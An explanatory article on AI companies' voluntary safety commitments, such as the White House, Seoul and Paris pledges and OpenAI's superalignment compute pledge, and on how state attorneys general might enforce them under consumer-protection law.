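# AI companies' public commitments and the state attorney-general lawsuits that test them

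## What AI companies promise, and when the law can hold them to it

The companies that build the most capable artificial-intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have made many public promises. They have told governments that they will test models for dangerous abilities before release, told customers which uses they will not support, and told the public that their products are safe. No law required most of these promises, so they are called voluntary commitments. In the United States, state attorneys general have begun to test some of them in court. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer, usually elected, who can sue companies on the public's behalf. These suits usually rely on consumer-protection statutes, which are state laws, often decades old, that ban unfair or deceptive business practices. Florida used its statute to sue OpenAI, the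 maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, in June 2026, and other states followed.

### Five kinds of promise

AI companies make some of their promises to governments. In July 2023, seven companies told the White House that their own staff and outside experts would test their models before release. Other promises appear in safety frameworks, where a company publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Usage policies set rules for customers. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy barred "military and warfare" uses of its models.

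Claims about a product are the most familiar kind of public commitment. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the model GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A company's stated mission is another kind. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, "benefits all of humanity".

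AI companies tend to make their most checkable promises in frameworks and pledges that few customers read, while their widely known promises, such as the mission, are vague. Much of the legal difficulty comes from this mismatch.

Few of these promises are contracts with the public. A contract requires each side to give something in exchange, and ChatGPT users gave nothing in exchange for a pledge at the White House. Companies also generally keep the right to rewrite their safety frameworks. A usage policy is part of a contract, but it mainly binds the customer. The terms of service that a user accepts are also a contract, but the company writes them and typically disclaims any guarantee that the product is accurate. Specific product claims are the main exception, because a seller's factual description can become a warranty to the buyer. Even then, one subscriber's loss is usually too small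 to justify a lawsuit.

Consumer-protection statutes can apply even when the company and the user have made no bargain. Florida's bans deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices in "trade or commerce", which it defines to include advertising, offering or distributing anything of value, by sale or otherwise. A free chatbot can therefore fall under it, and Florida also argues that users give OpenAI their data in exchange for ChatGPT. Such statutes make no exception for new technology. "No law has an AI exemption," the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote in *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

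The link to commerce still matters. A pledge signed in Washington is not obviously an advertisement. Arguing that the pledge is marketing becomes much easier if the company repeats it on the page where it sells subscriptions.

### The elements of deception

Many states take their test for deception from federal law. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, condensed its past cases into a three-part test in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). A representation, omission or practice must be likely to mislead; the agency judges it from the standpoint of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances; and it must be material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. In its case against OpenAI, Florida quotes nearly the same words from its own supreme court.

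The analysis starts with what the company said or left out. The meaning of an express statement comes from its words. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, including how its phrases work together. An omission counts if the missing information would have kept the rest of the message from misleading people, but not merely because disclosure would have helped consumers. Florida, for example, alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as able to help run a 2,000-acre farm without disclosing that it can make mistakes.

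The next test is how the statement would likely affect a reasonable person. The state does not have to show that it fooled anyone. But a company is not liable for every foolish reading, such as the FTC's example of a buyer who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If a company aims a message at a particular group, such as children, the standard is a reasonable member of that group. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Fine print may not correct a misleading headline, so a notice under the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes is not an automatic defence.

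Materiality is often the easiest element to prove for a safety claim. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. It reasons in part that a business would not pay to advertise something it thought consumers did not care about. That reasoning fits a product page better than a forty-page safety framework written for researchers and officials, and a company could fairly question whether anyone has chosen a chatbot because of such a document.

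A company can break the rule without intending to deceive, for example by making a claim it carelessly believed, though its state of mind may affect the penalty. The FTC letter is only one agency's statement of policy. Two commissioners declined to join it, and state courts can depart from it.

### Abandoned promises and puffery

The FTC defines a misrepresentation as a statement "contrary to fact". "Outsiders tested this model" is true or false on the day a company publishes it, but "Outsiders will test our next model" is a promise. If the company meant it and later changed its mind, it broke its word without having stated a false fact. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement described an organisation "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Florida alleges that this lasted until March 2019, when OpenAI opened a profit-making arm. On its own, the announcement would be a weak basis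 for a deception claim, because OpenAI may well have meant what it said in 2015 and it made the change in public, years before ChatGPT had any customers.

A broken promise is more readily deceptive if the company never intended to keep it, because making a promise implies an intention to keep it. The FTC similarly treats opinions as actionable when the speaker does not honestly hold them. It also lists "failure to perform promised services" among the practices it has found deceptive. If a company keeps repeating a promise after it has stopped being true, the promise becomes a false statement about the present.

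New Mexico's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook, shows how far a state can hold a company to its public statements. Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had harvested Facebook users' data to target advertisements in the 2016 US election. Facebook then promised to audit suspicious apps, ban developers who had misused data and notify everyone affected (Hendricks 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*). In September 2026 a Santa Fe jury found wilful violations in this and four other categories of statement, many of them public remarks by executives. District Judge Francis Mathew then found that Facebook had notified users about just two apps out of thousands, and that it had kept making its promises after its own employees warned that it could not keep them (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). An AI company's promise to test its models resembles Facebook's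 promise to audit apps, because the public cannot watch either kind of work. However, the ruling comes from a trial court, and Meta expects to win on appeal.

Lawyers use the term "puffery" for praise that is too vague to be false and that no reasonable person would rely on. The FTC generally does not challenge exaggerations that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but its judgment can depend on context. It refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery in advertisements for a television antenna, because the seller's other inflated claims led buyers to take the phrase more seriously.

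A claim is easier to challenge if someone could check it. Altman's line about Ph.D. level experts might pass as a boast, but OpenAI's statement that its ChatGPT agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data-science tasks is harder to excuse because it refers to a measurement. Florida goes further and alleges that it was deceptive for OpenAI to present safety as a core part of its mission, arguing that the company knew ChatGPT often gives false or dangerous information. This is one of the more ambitious parts of the complaint, because a company can be dedicated to safety and still sell a product that fails. The state will probably need evidence that OpenAI's dedication was a pretence.

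### The elements of unfairness

An unfairness claim does not require a promise. It concerns what a company did, so it can cover conduct the company said nothing about. Under FTC (1980), a letter to two senators, a practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Congress wrote these principles into federal law in 1994.

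Physical danger can count as substantial injury, as can a small harm to many people, but emotional impact ordinarily does not. This distinction matters for chatbots because Florida alleges addiction and lost thinking skills as well as suicides and shootings.

An AI company's strongest argument is probably the benefits of its chatbot, since a great many people find chatbots useful. The strength of that argument depends largely on how the state describes the practice it is challenging. Florida's objections include offering ChatGPT to children without age verification or parental consent, and the benefits of leaving out those safeguards are smaller than the benefits of the chatbot as a whole.

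The FTC expects buyers to avoid harm by comparing products and rejecting bad ones, but it recognises that they cannot do so when a seller withholds critical information. A parent who knows that a chatbot sometimes discusses methods of self-harm is better placed to keep a child away from it than one who has not been told.

Florida pleads both this three-part test and an older one, under which a practice is unfair if it violates settled public policy and is also "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous" or seriously harmful to consumers. The two tests can lead to different results. The FTC wrote in 1980 that it had never relied on unethical conduct as an independent ground and would not do so in future, because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. North Carolina has used a similar list of adjectives, and Sawchak (2012) complained that courts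 there usually cannot explain why a practice meets or fails it, which makes cases hard to predict. The same vagueness makes the older wording attractive to an attorney general, who can argue, without a full accounting of costs and benefits, that releasing a product in a reckless hurry was wrong.

### What an attorney general can do

State laws commonly let an attorney general demand documents and sworn testimony before suing, through a subpoena or a similar order called a civil investigative demand. This may be the most important power for cases about safety promises, because only a company's internal records are likely to show whether it did the testing it promised and what its staff thought of that testing.

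An attorney general can ask a court for an injunction, which orders a company to do something or to stop doing it. Florida wants one that would stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent. New Mexico has asked for an independent monitor over Meta, but Judge Mathew has not yet ruled on the request. An attorney general can also seek restitution, which returns money to consumers, and disgorgement, which takes away the company's gains.

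Civil penalties are separate from any compensation and go to the state. Florida's statute allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and "wilful" includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. New Mexico's maximum is $5,000.

A private plaintiff who sues over a false statement usually has to show a personal loss, and often that they relied on the statement. An attorney general who seeks penalties or an injunction usually has to show neither. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports that Meta's lawyer Matthew Nicholson objected at a hearing that the jury "didn't make findings that any New Mexican heard or saw these statements". The judge imposed the penalty anyway. Companies also raise free speech and legal immunity as defenses, which can defeat a suit even when the state proves every element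 of its case.

### Two sentences on an invented website

Suppose a company called Larch sells a chatbot subscription to families. Its sales page includes the statements "We are committed to safety" and "Every model is tested by outsiders before release." Outside experts tested the first two of its three models, but Larch released the third without outside testing because a competitor was about to launch.

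The sentence about testing is an express statement of fact that becomes false on the day of the third release. A reasonable parent would believe it. It is presumably material both because it is an express claim and because it concerns safety. Larch could argue that the sentence is still literally true, perhaps because a contractor spent an afternoon with an early version of the third model, or because the company regards that model as an update of the second. These arguments help only if reasonable parents would not have read the sentence as a promise of real testing for each new product. Internal messages about the skipped test would be strong evidence of wilfulness.

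"We are committed to safety" is much harder to challenge. It names no test or standard, and a court could well call it puffery if it stood alone. Its position on the page helps the state somewhat, because parents may read the claim about testing as proof of the commitment. The state's case would be stronger if the subpoenaed records showed that Larch had closed its safety team a month earlier, because the company would then have claimed a commitment it had already given up.

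The promise could instead read, "Every model will be tested by outsiders." If Larch meant this and announced before the third release that it was dropping the practice, there is little basis for a deception claim. If it said nothing and left the page up, new subscribers were still signing up relying on a plan that Larch had abandoned. An unfairness claim could still be possible even after an honest announcement, but only if the untested model caused substantial harm, or a significant risk of it, that families could not reasonably avoid.

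### Counting violations

Suppose the state wins, and the statute allows up to $2,500 for each violation, the ordinary maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law. The maximum penalty for the same conduct then depends on how the court counts violations. If Larch published the false sentence in 40 places and the court counts statements, the maximum is $100,000. If the court counts the one million consumers whom the sentence misled, the maximum is $2.5 billion. If it multiplies the two, on the theory that all 40 statements reached each consumer, there are 40 million violations and the maximum is $100 billion.

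Courts have not settled on one unit for counting violations. In California's case against Johnson & Johnson over surgical mesh, the trial judge counted communications. The judge found 153,351 violations of one statute and 121,844 of another in misleading instructions and marketing, and imposed a civil penalty of $1,250 for each (Tushnet, *Cal. retains over $300 million in civil penalties against J&J on appeal*, 2022). The company objected to counting each conversation between a sales representative and a doctor. In 2022 the appeal court struck out $42 million in penalties for oral communications because the evidence did not support them, and upheld the other $302 million (Mealey's, *Panel strikes $42M from nearly $344M verdict against J&J*, 2022).

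In that case the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, argued for counting the consumers a company advertised to, rather than the number of communications. That would have helped the defendant, because mesh marketing could reach the same doctor repeatedly. But it would usually help the state when the communication is a website that millions of people can read.

In a case over child safety on Meta's platforms, New Mexico based its request for more than $2 billion on 207,800 monthly teenage users. The jury instead chose 37,500 users on each of two counts and did not explain the figure in court, according to the Santa Fe radio station KSFR (2026). In the separate Cambridge Analytica case, the state counted the whole population, arguing that Facebook's statements had deceived even people who did not use Facebook. That jury accepted the argument and found 2.1 million violations on certain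 counts.

| Case | Unit counted | Violations | Amount for each | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. Johnson & Johnson | Communications | 275,195 | $1,250 | $344 million, cut to $302 million on appeal |
| New Mexico v. Meta, child safety | Teenage users, on two counts | 75,000 | $5,000 | $375 million |
| New Mexico v. Meta, Cambridge Analytica | Statements multiplied by people | 43.9 million | about $570 | $25 billion |

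Judges can also control the total through the amount they charge for each violation. Judge Mathew held that the Cambridge Analytica violations justified the full $5,000 each, or nearly $219.5 billion in total, and then reduced the sum to $25 billion. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, while Meta had argued for no more than about $3.45 billion and called a massive fine unconstitutional. Meta also argues that New Mexico's statute does not protect people who were not using Facebook at the time, and the number of violations will fall if a higher court agrees.

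Johnson & Johnson (2022) raised a related complaint in its petition to the US Supreme Court, arguing that it had no fair notice of such penalties for materials that nobody had proved reached consumers. The Court declined to take the case, which left the California judgment in place but did not settle the question for other states. An attorney general suing an AI company may have better evidence that a promise reached consumers, because such promises are usually published on a web page and the company's own logs may show how many people in the state opened it.

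## Pledges to governments: the White House, Seoul and Paris commitments

AI companies made their main promises to governments at the White House from July 2023, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in Paris in November 2026. These promises are less directly addressed to customers than those on a company's own website, where logs can show who opened them. None of the three sets of commitments carries a penalty, but they contain unusually specific statements about testing and disclosure, and researchers have checked many of these against what the companies published.

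### The White House commitments

The Biden administration collected companies' commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the three rounds in detail.

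The three-page document contains eight commitments, and the one on testing is the most detailed. The companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to learn what harm it can do. Independent experts were to take part "for all major public releases of new models within scope". The testers were to look closely at whether a model makes weapons easier to build, helps find or exploit software flaws, can control physical equipment or copy itself, or discriminates. The other commitments cover sharing information about dangers, protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, labelling AI-generated images and audio, reporting publicly on each model, researching risks to society, and applying AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

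Which models the pledges cover depends on the meaning of "within scope". The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier, and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. A company could take the frontier to advance as better models came out, which would exclude any new model that only matched its rivals. The September version covered models more powerful than the signer's own best, so it could apply to a new model from a company far behind the leaders.

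The signers said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but that did not undo what the companies had promised.

### How the signers scored

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. The testing commitment became three indicators: whether the company's staff had tested the model, whether outsiders had, and whether the tests covered all the listed risks. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators required 480 judgments. Two researchers made each judgment separately and agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They counted only what the companies themselves had disclosed by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and newspaper investigations.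 For indicators about a particular model, they assessed each company's flagship.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
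| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | 53% |
| Test models, internally and externally | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The study gives an average score of 17% in its summary and 23% in its detailed results, because the summary lists Palantir among the companies with no points and the detailed table gives it all three. The commitment ranks last on either figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two points out of three.

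The testing result may matter more to the public because safety before release was the first duty the companies accepted. Of the seven original signers, only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had published adequate evidence that outsiders had red-teamed their flagship models. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had shown that their tests covered every risk on the White House list.

Companies did well on several promises. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, direct access to their models. Those two companies and Microsoft earned full marks for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. All 16 signers reported what their models could do, although companies have commercial reasons to do that anyway. The 92% for labelling is somewhat inflated, because half the companies made no image or audio models and received the points automatically. The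 eight that did make them still averaged 84%, and most of them followed a shared industry standard for recording where content came from.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other signers. The original seven also scored higher than the companies that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed anyone's behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed, and the White House did not ask for that information.

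### What a public record can prove

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have acted. Weight security is the clearest example, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help attackers. A low score on weight security is a reason to investigate, and an attorney general could subpoena information that the researchers could not get.

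The commitment to report publicly is easier for outsiders to check, because keeping it requires publishing. Only five of the 16 signers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had published adequate safety evaluations of their flagship models. This is probably the study's best evidence of broken promises. But a company such as Inflection, which signed the July 2023 text, could reply that it had never released a model more powerful than the industry frontier and so had nothing it was required to report.

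A point can also overstate how well a company has behaved. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them, partly because phrases such as "protecting children" set no standard. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In the New Mexico child-safety case, Meta's conduct towards teenagers led to a $375 million penalty. A company can easily earn a point for taking some step to protect children and still be found in court to have broken the law.

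Some companies have also reported on their own compliance. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave it no credit because they required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme but did not say that it covered AI systems. Claims like these are more useful in a deception case than the original pledge, because evidence can show that they were false when the company made them. Anthropic keeps a web page that lists each of its commitments beside what it has done to meet it. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, which would also give a state a list of factual claims to check.

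### Seoul and the promise to publish a framework

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The list was more international than the White House one, with Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai) alongside xAI and most of the large American developers. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define in it what level of risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

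That let the public easily check whether a document existed by a given date. The documents got little attention at the summit itself. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that participating organisations hastily arranged presentations of the companies' frameworks in hotels around the city.

Some signers still had no framework long after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular scorecard from a nonprofit working to reduce large-scale risks, covers seven of the Seoul signers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks and later expanded them. Z.ai had published none by June 2026, sixteen months late, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one.

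The institute found that even the fuller published frameworks sometimes lack measurable limits, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, so the framework's limits have no practical effect. Such a company has kept its promise to publish a framework but missed most of the promise's purpose. A consumer-protection claim based only on the Seoul text would therefore be difficult, unless the company had told the public that its limits controlled its releases.

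Companies can also fall short on timing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card, the report on the model's tests and limitations, about three weeks later. Google told critics that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. The delay was arguably consistent with the White House commitments, which included reports on new models but set no deadline. But people were using the model during those weeks without published test results to inform their decisions. The scores of Wang and colleagues do not capture this episode because their evidence ends in 2024, and a yes-or-no indicator would not distinguish a prompt report from a late one.

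### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the index is broader than the White House study and relies more on judgment. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered public documents and answers to a company survey up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded each area against absolute standards, and each chose how much weight to give each indicator. The final grades are averages of the experts' grades, which the institute does not publish individually.

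| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D | F | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F | D- |
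| Mistral | not graded | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades deserve little weight. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. The gap between the top three companies and the rest is much larger, with Google DeepMind in third place at 2.01 and Meta in fourth at 1.32.

The index's experts also credited OpenAI with strong external testing, Google DeepMind with strong protection for its watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI-generated content), and Meta with rewards for reporting flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. The 2023 commitments covered all three subjects. Anthropic led five of the index's six areas, partly because it publishes much of the written guidance that shapes its models' behaviour.

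The companies scored worst on "existential safety", which concerns plans for keeping control of systems far more capable than today's. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. The experts also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development if a model became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported the results, concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a lasting alternative.

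DeepSeek got a failing grade overall, but it broke none of the White House, Seoul or Paris pledges because it had signed none of them. Mistral signed in both Seoul and Paris, so its F for safety frameworks matters more. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades don't measure how safe a particular product is, because they mix technical testing with matters such as governance and transparency. Some of the experts also hold strong views about the industry. David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called the companies' lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous". A company's lawyer would raise that if a state relied on the grades in court. The evidence the index collects on each company is more useful to an investigator than the grades themselves.

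### Paris and the pledges of late 2026

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The first list of signers, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), names six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch government's version from the next day, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which explains the added countries but not the missing company. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks.

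The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that turned an evaluator away could say that evaluation was not appropriate or not its existing practice. The 2023 White House commitments were firmer, because companies promised to involve outside experts in every major release within scope.

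In another respect, the Paris Call goes further than the White House commitments. The developers promised to build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The 2023 testing promise concerned public releases, so it did little about models that a company used only internally. The shutdown promise is also fairly concrete, since an inspector could ask to see the mechanism work.

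The signers also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The effect of this commitment depends on each country's standards, and the United States has no federal law setting them for the most advanced models. The declaration contains no deadlines for the companies and no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised it as weak.

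Six weeks earlier, on 29 September, Google and Meta had signed a different pledge, the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, together with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that it calls for internal controls to monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking other systems, independent audits, and a board-level committee to review the company's progress. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that left other questions unanswered. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating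 ambition*, summarised the terms more drily as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluation by 31 December, and to have internal controls and independent review committees in place by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding, while a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the underlying accord as "nonbinding". Both descriptions can be true if the companies agreed to the dates but face no penalty for missing them, and LaCasse notes that the consequences, if any, are unknown.

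In the same week, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signers of the Dumfries House Principles, a set of ten that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. The signers promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design". A court could well treat that phrase as puffery if it appeared alone in an advertisement. A court can determine as a matter of fact whether a company has hired an outside auditor by 31 December, but that finding will not show how much of the company's models the auditor was allowed to examine.

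## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power for safety research

On 5 July 2023, about two weeks before it signed the White House commitments, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. Alignment research tries to make AI systems follow human intent, and the team was to find out how to do this for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how, that failure could lead to human extinction, and that it wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. To show that it was serious, it promised the work 20% of its computing power, or "compute".

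### The wording of the pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence. The percentage applies only to computing power secured by July 2023, so later purchases do not increase the promised amount. Leike soon told the podcast host Wiblin that this meant everything OpenAI could use at the time plus everything it had on order.

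It is less clear who was to receive the compute. The announcement's opening lines introduce the new team and promise the compute to "this effort". Further down, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but expects "many teams" to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". In *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), an interview from the same month, he described it as going to "this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". OpenAI could therefore give the team less than 20% and still keep its word if other teams used the rest on the same problem. But it also wrote that the new work was in addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe, so compute for those efforts should not count.

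The announcement didn't include a schedule either. One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that nobody ever explained whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or a little in each of the first three years and most of it in the fourth.

### Refused requests and a disbanded team

Six anonymous sources who knew the team's work told Kahn, of Fortune, that the team drew its compute from OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget and never got close to 20% of what the company had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for more between budgets, but executives routinely turned the team down. Five of the six said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Sam Altman and Altman returned within days. The sixth said the team had been short of compute from the start. The team still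 published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

Leike resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever's departure. He wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He gave no figures, but his account is stronger evidence than the anonymous ones because he put his name to it when former staff who criticised OpenAI risked losing their equity under its exit agreements. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other groups. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones.

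In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that OpenAI was keeping the promise over multiple years, NDTV reported. He still measured the 20% against "the computing resources we had secured", but said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company.

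Altman worded the pledge more loosely the next day. In a post reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*, he said OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to "safety efforts" throughout the company. He did not limit this to computing power OpenAI had already secured, so it sounds like a fifth of the company's total, a far larger promise. But it is easier to meet in one respect, because "safety efforts" can include the product work that the 2023 announcement had treated as separate.

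Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its resources at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted in *OpenAI #16*, from the newsletter thezvi. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

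### What a share of 1% to 2% can prove

The New Yorker's percentage and OpenAI's are shares of different totals. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023. The pledge is then 20 units, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. Those 5 units are 2% of the company's compute when it uses 250 units a year, and 1% when it uses 500. Researchers could therefore receive everything OpenAI had promised and still accurately report that they were getting 1% to 2% of the company's compute.

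| Reading of the pledge | Units due in an early year | Share if OpenAI uses 250 | Share if OpenAI uses 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5 | 2% | 1% |
| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20 | 8% | 4% |
| 1% to 2% of the base each year, the rest in year four | 1 to 2 | 0.4% to 0.8% | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| 20% of all current compute | 50 to 100 | 20% | 20% |

The reported share therefore does not prove a breach on its own. The statement by Kahn's sources that the team never came close to 20% of the 2023 base does not prove one either, because an even schedule would have given the team only about 4% of that base by May 2024.

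But this defence works only if OpenAI's yearly use had already reached at least two and a half times the 2023 base while the team existed. That is a lot of growth in ten months, especially as the base included chips that had not yet arrived. If OpenAI used 100 units in that first year, a share of 1% to 2% was one or two units, well short of five. OpenAI would then have to argue that it always meant to deliver most of the compute later.

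Two figures would largely show whether OpenAI has kept its pledge: the compute it had secured by 5 July 2023, including orders, and the compute all its teams have since used on aligning superintelligence. The second should be measured in computation rather than hours, because newer chips do more per hour. An internal schedule, if OpenAI ever wrote one, would show how much was due by the time the team closed. Kwon's answer on the pledge and Altman's post included neither the figures nor a schedule.

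The four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its pledge. Because of its growth, doing so would probably take only a small share of its current computing power. In the invented example, a company using 500 units a year uses 20 units in about fifteen days.

### Ten months of the four years

The team lasted from July 2023 to May 2024, a little over a fifth of the promised period. Closing it did not necessarily break the pledge, because OpenAI had promised the compute to a problem and expected many teams to work on it. There was also a reasonable argument for the change, since several AI safety experts told The Information that separating superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake from the start.

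But compute is of little use without researchers. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, that nearly half the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024. William Saunders, a former member of the superalignment team, told the Senate that September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). Both men had quit in protest or disappointment, so they were hardly neutral, but they knew the people involved. Tech Brew reports that when the New Yorker asked to interview OpenAI's researchers on existential safety, a representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's confusion is weak evidence of what researchers were doing, but it would be surprising if the company were spending a fifth of its 2023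 compute on the subject.

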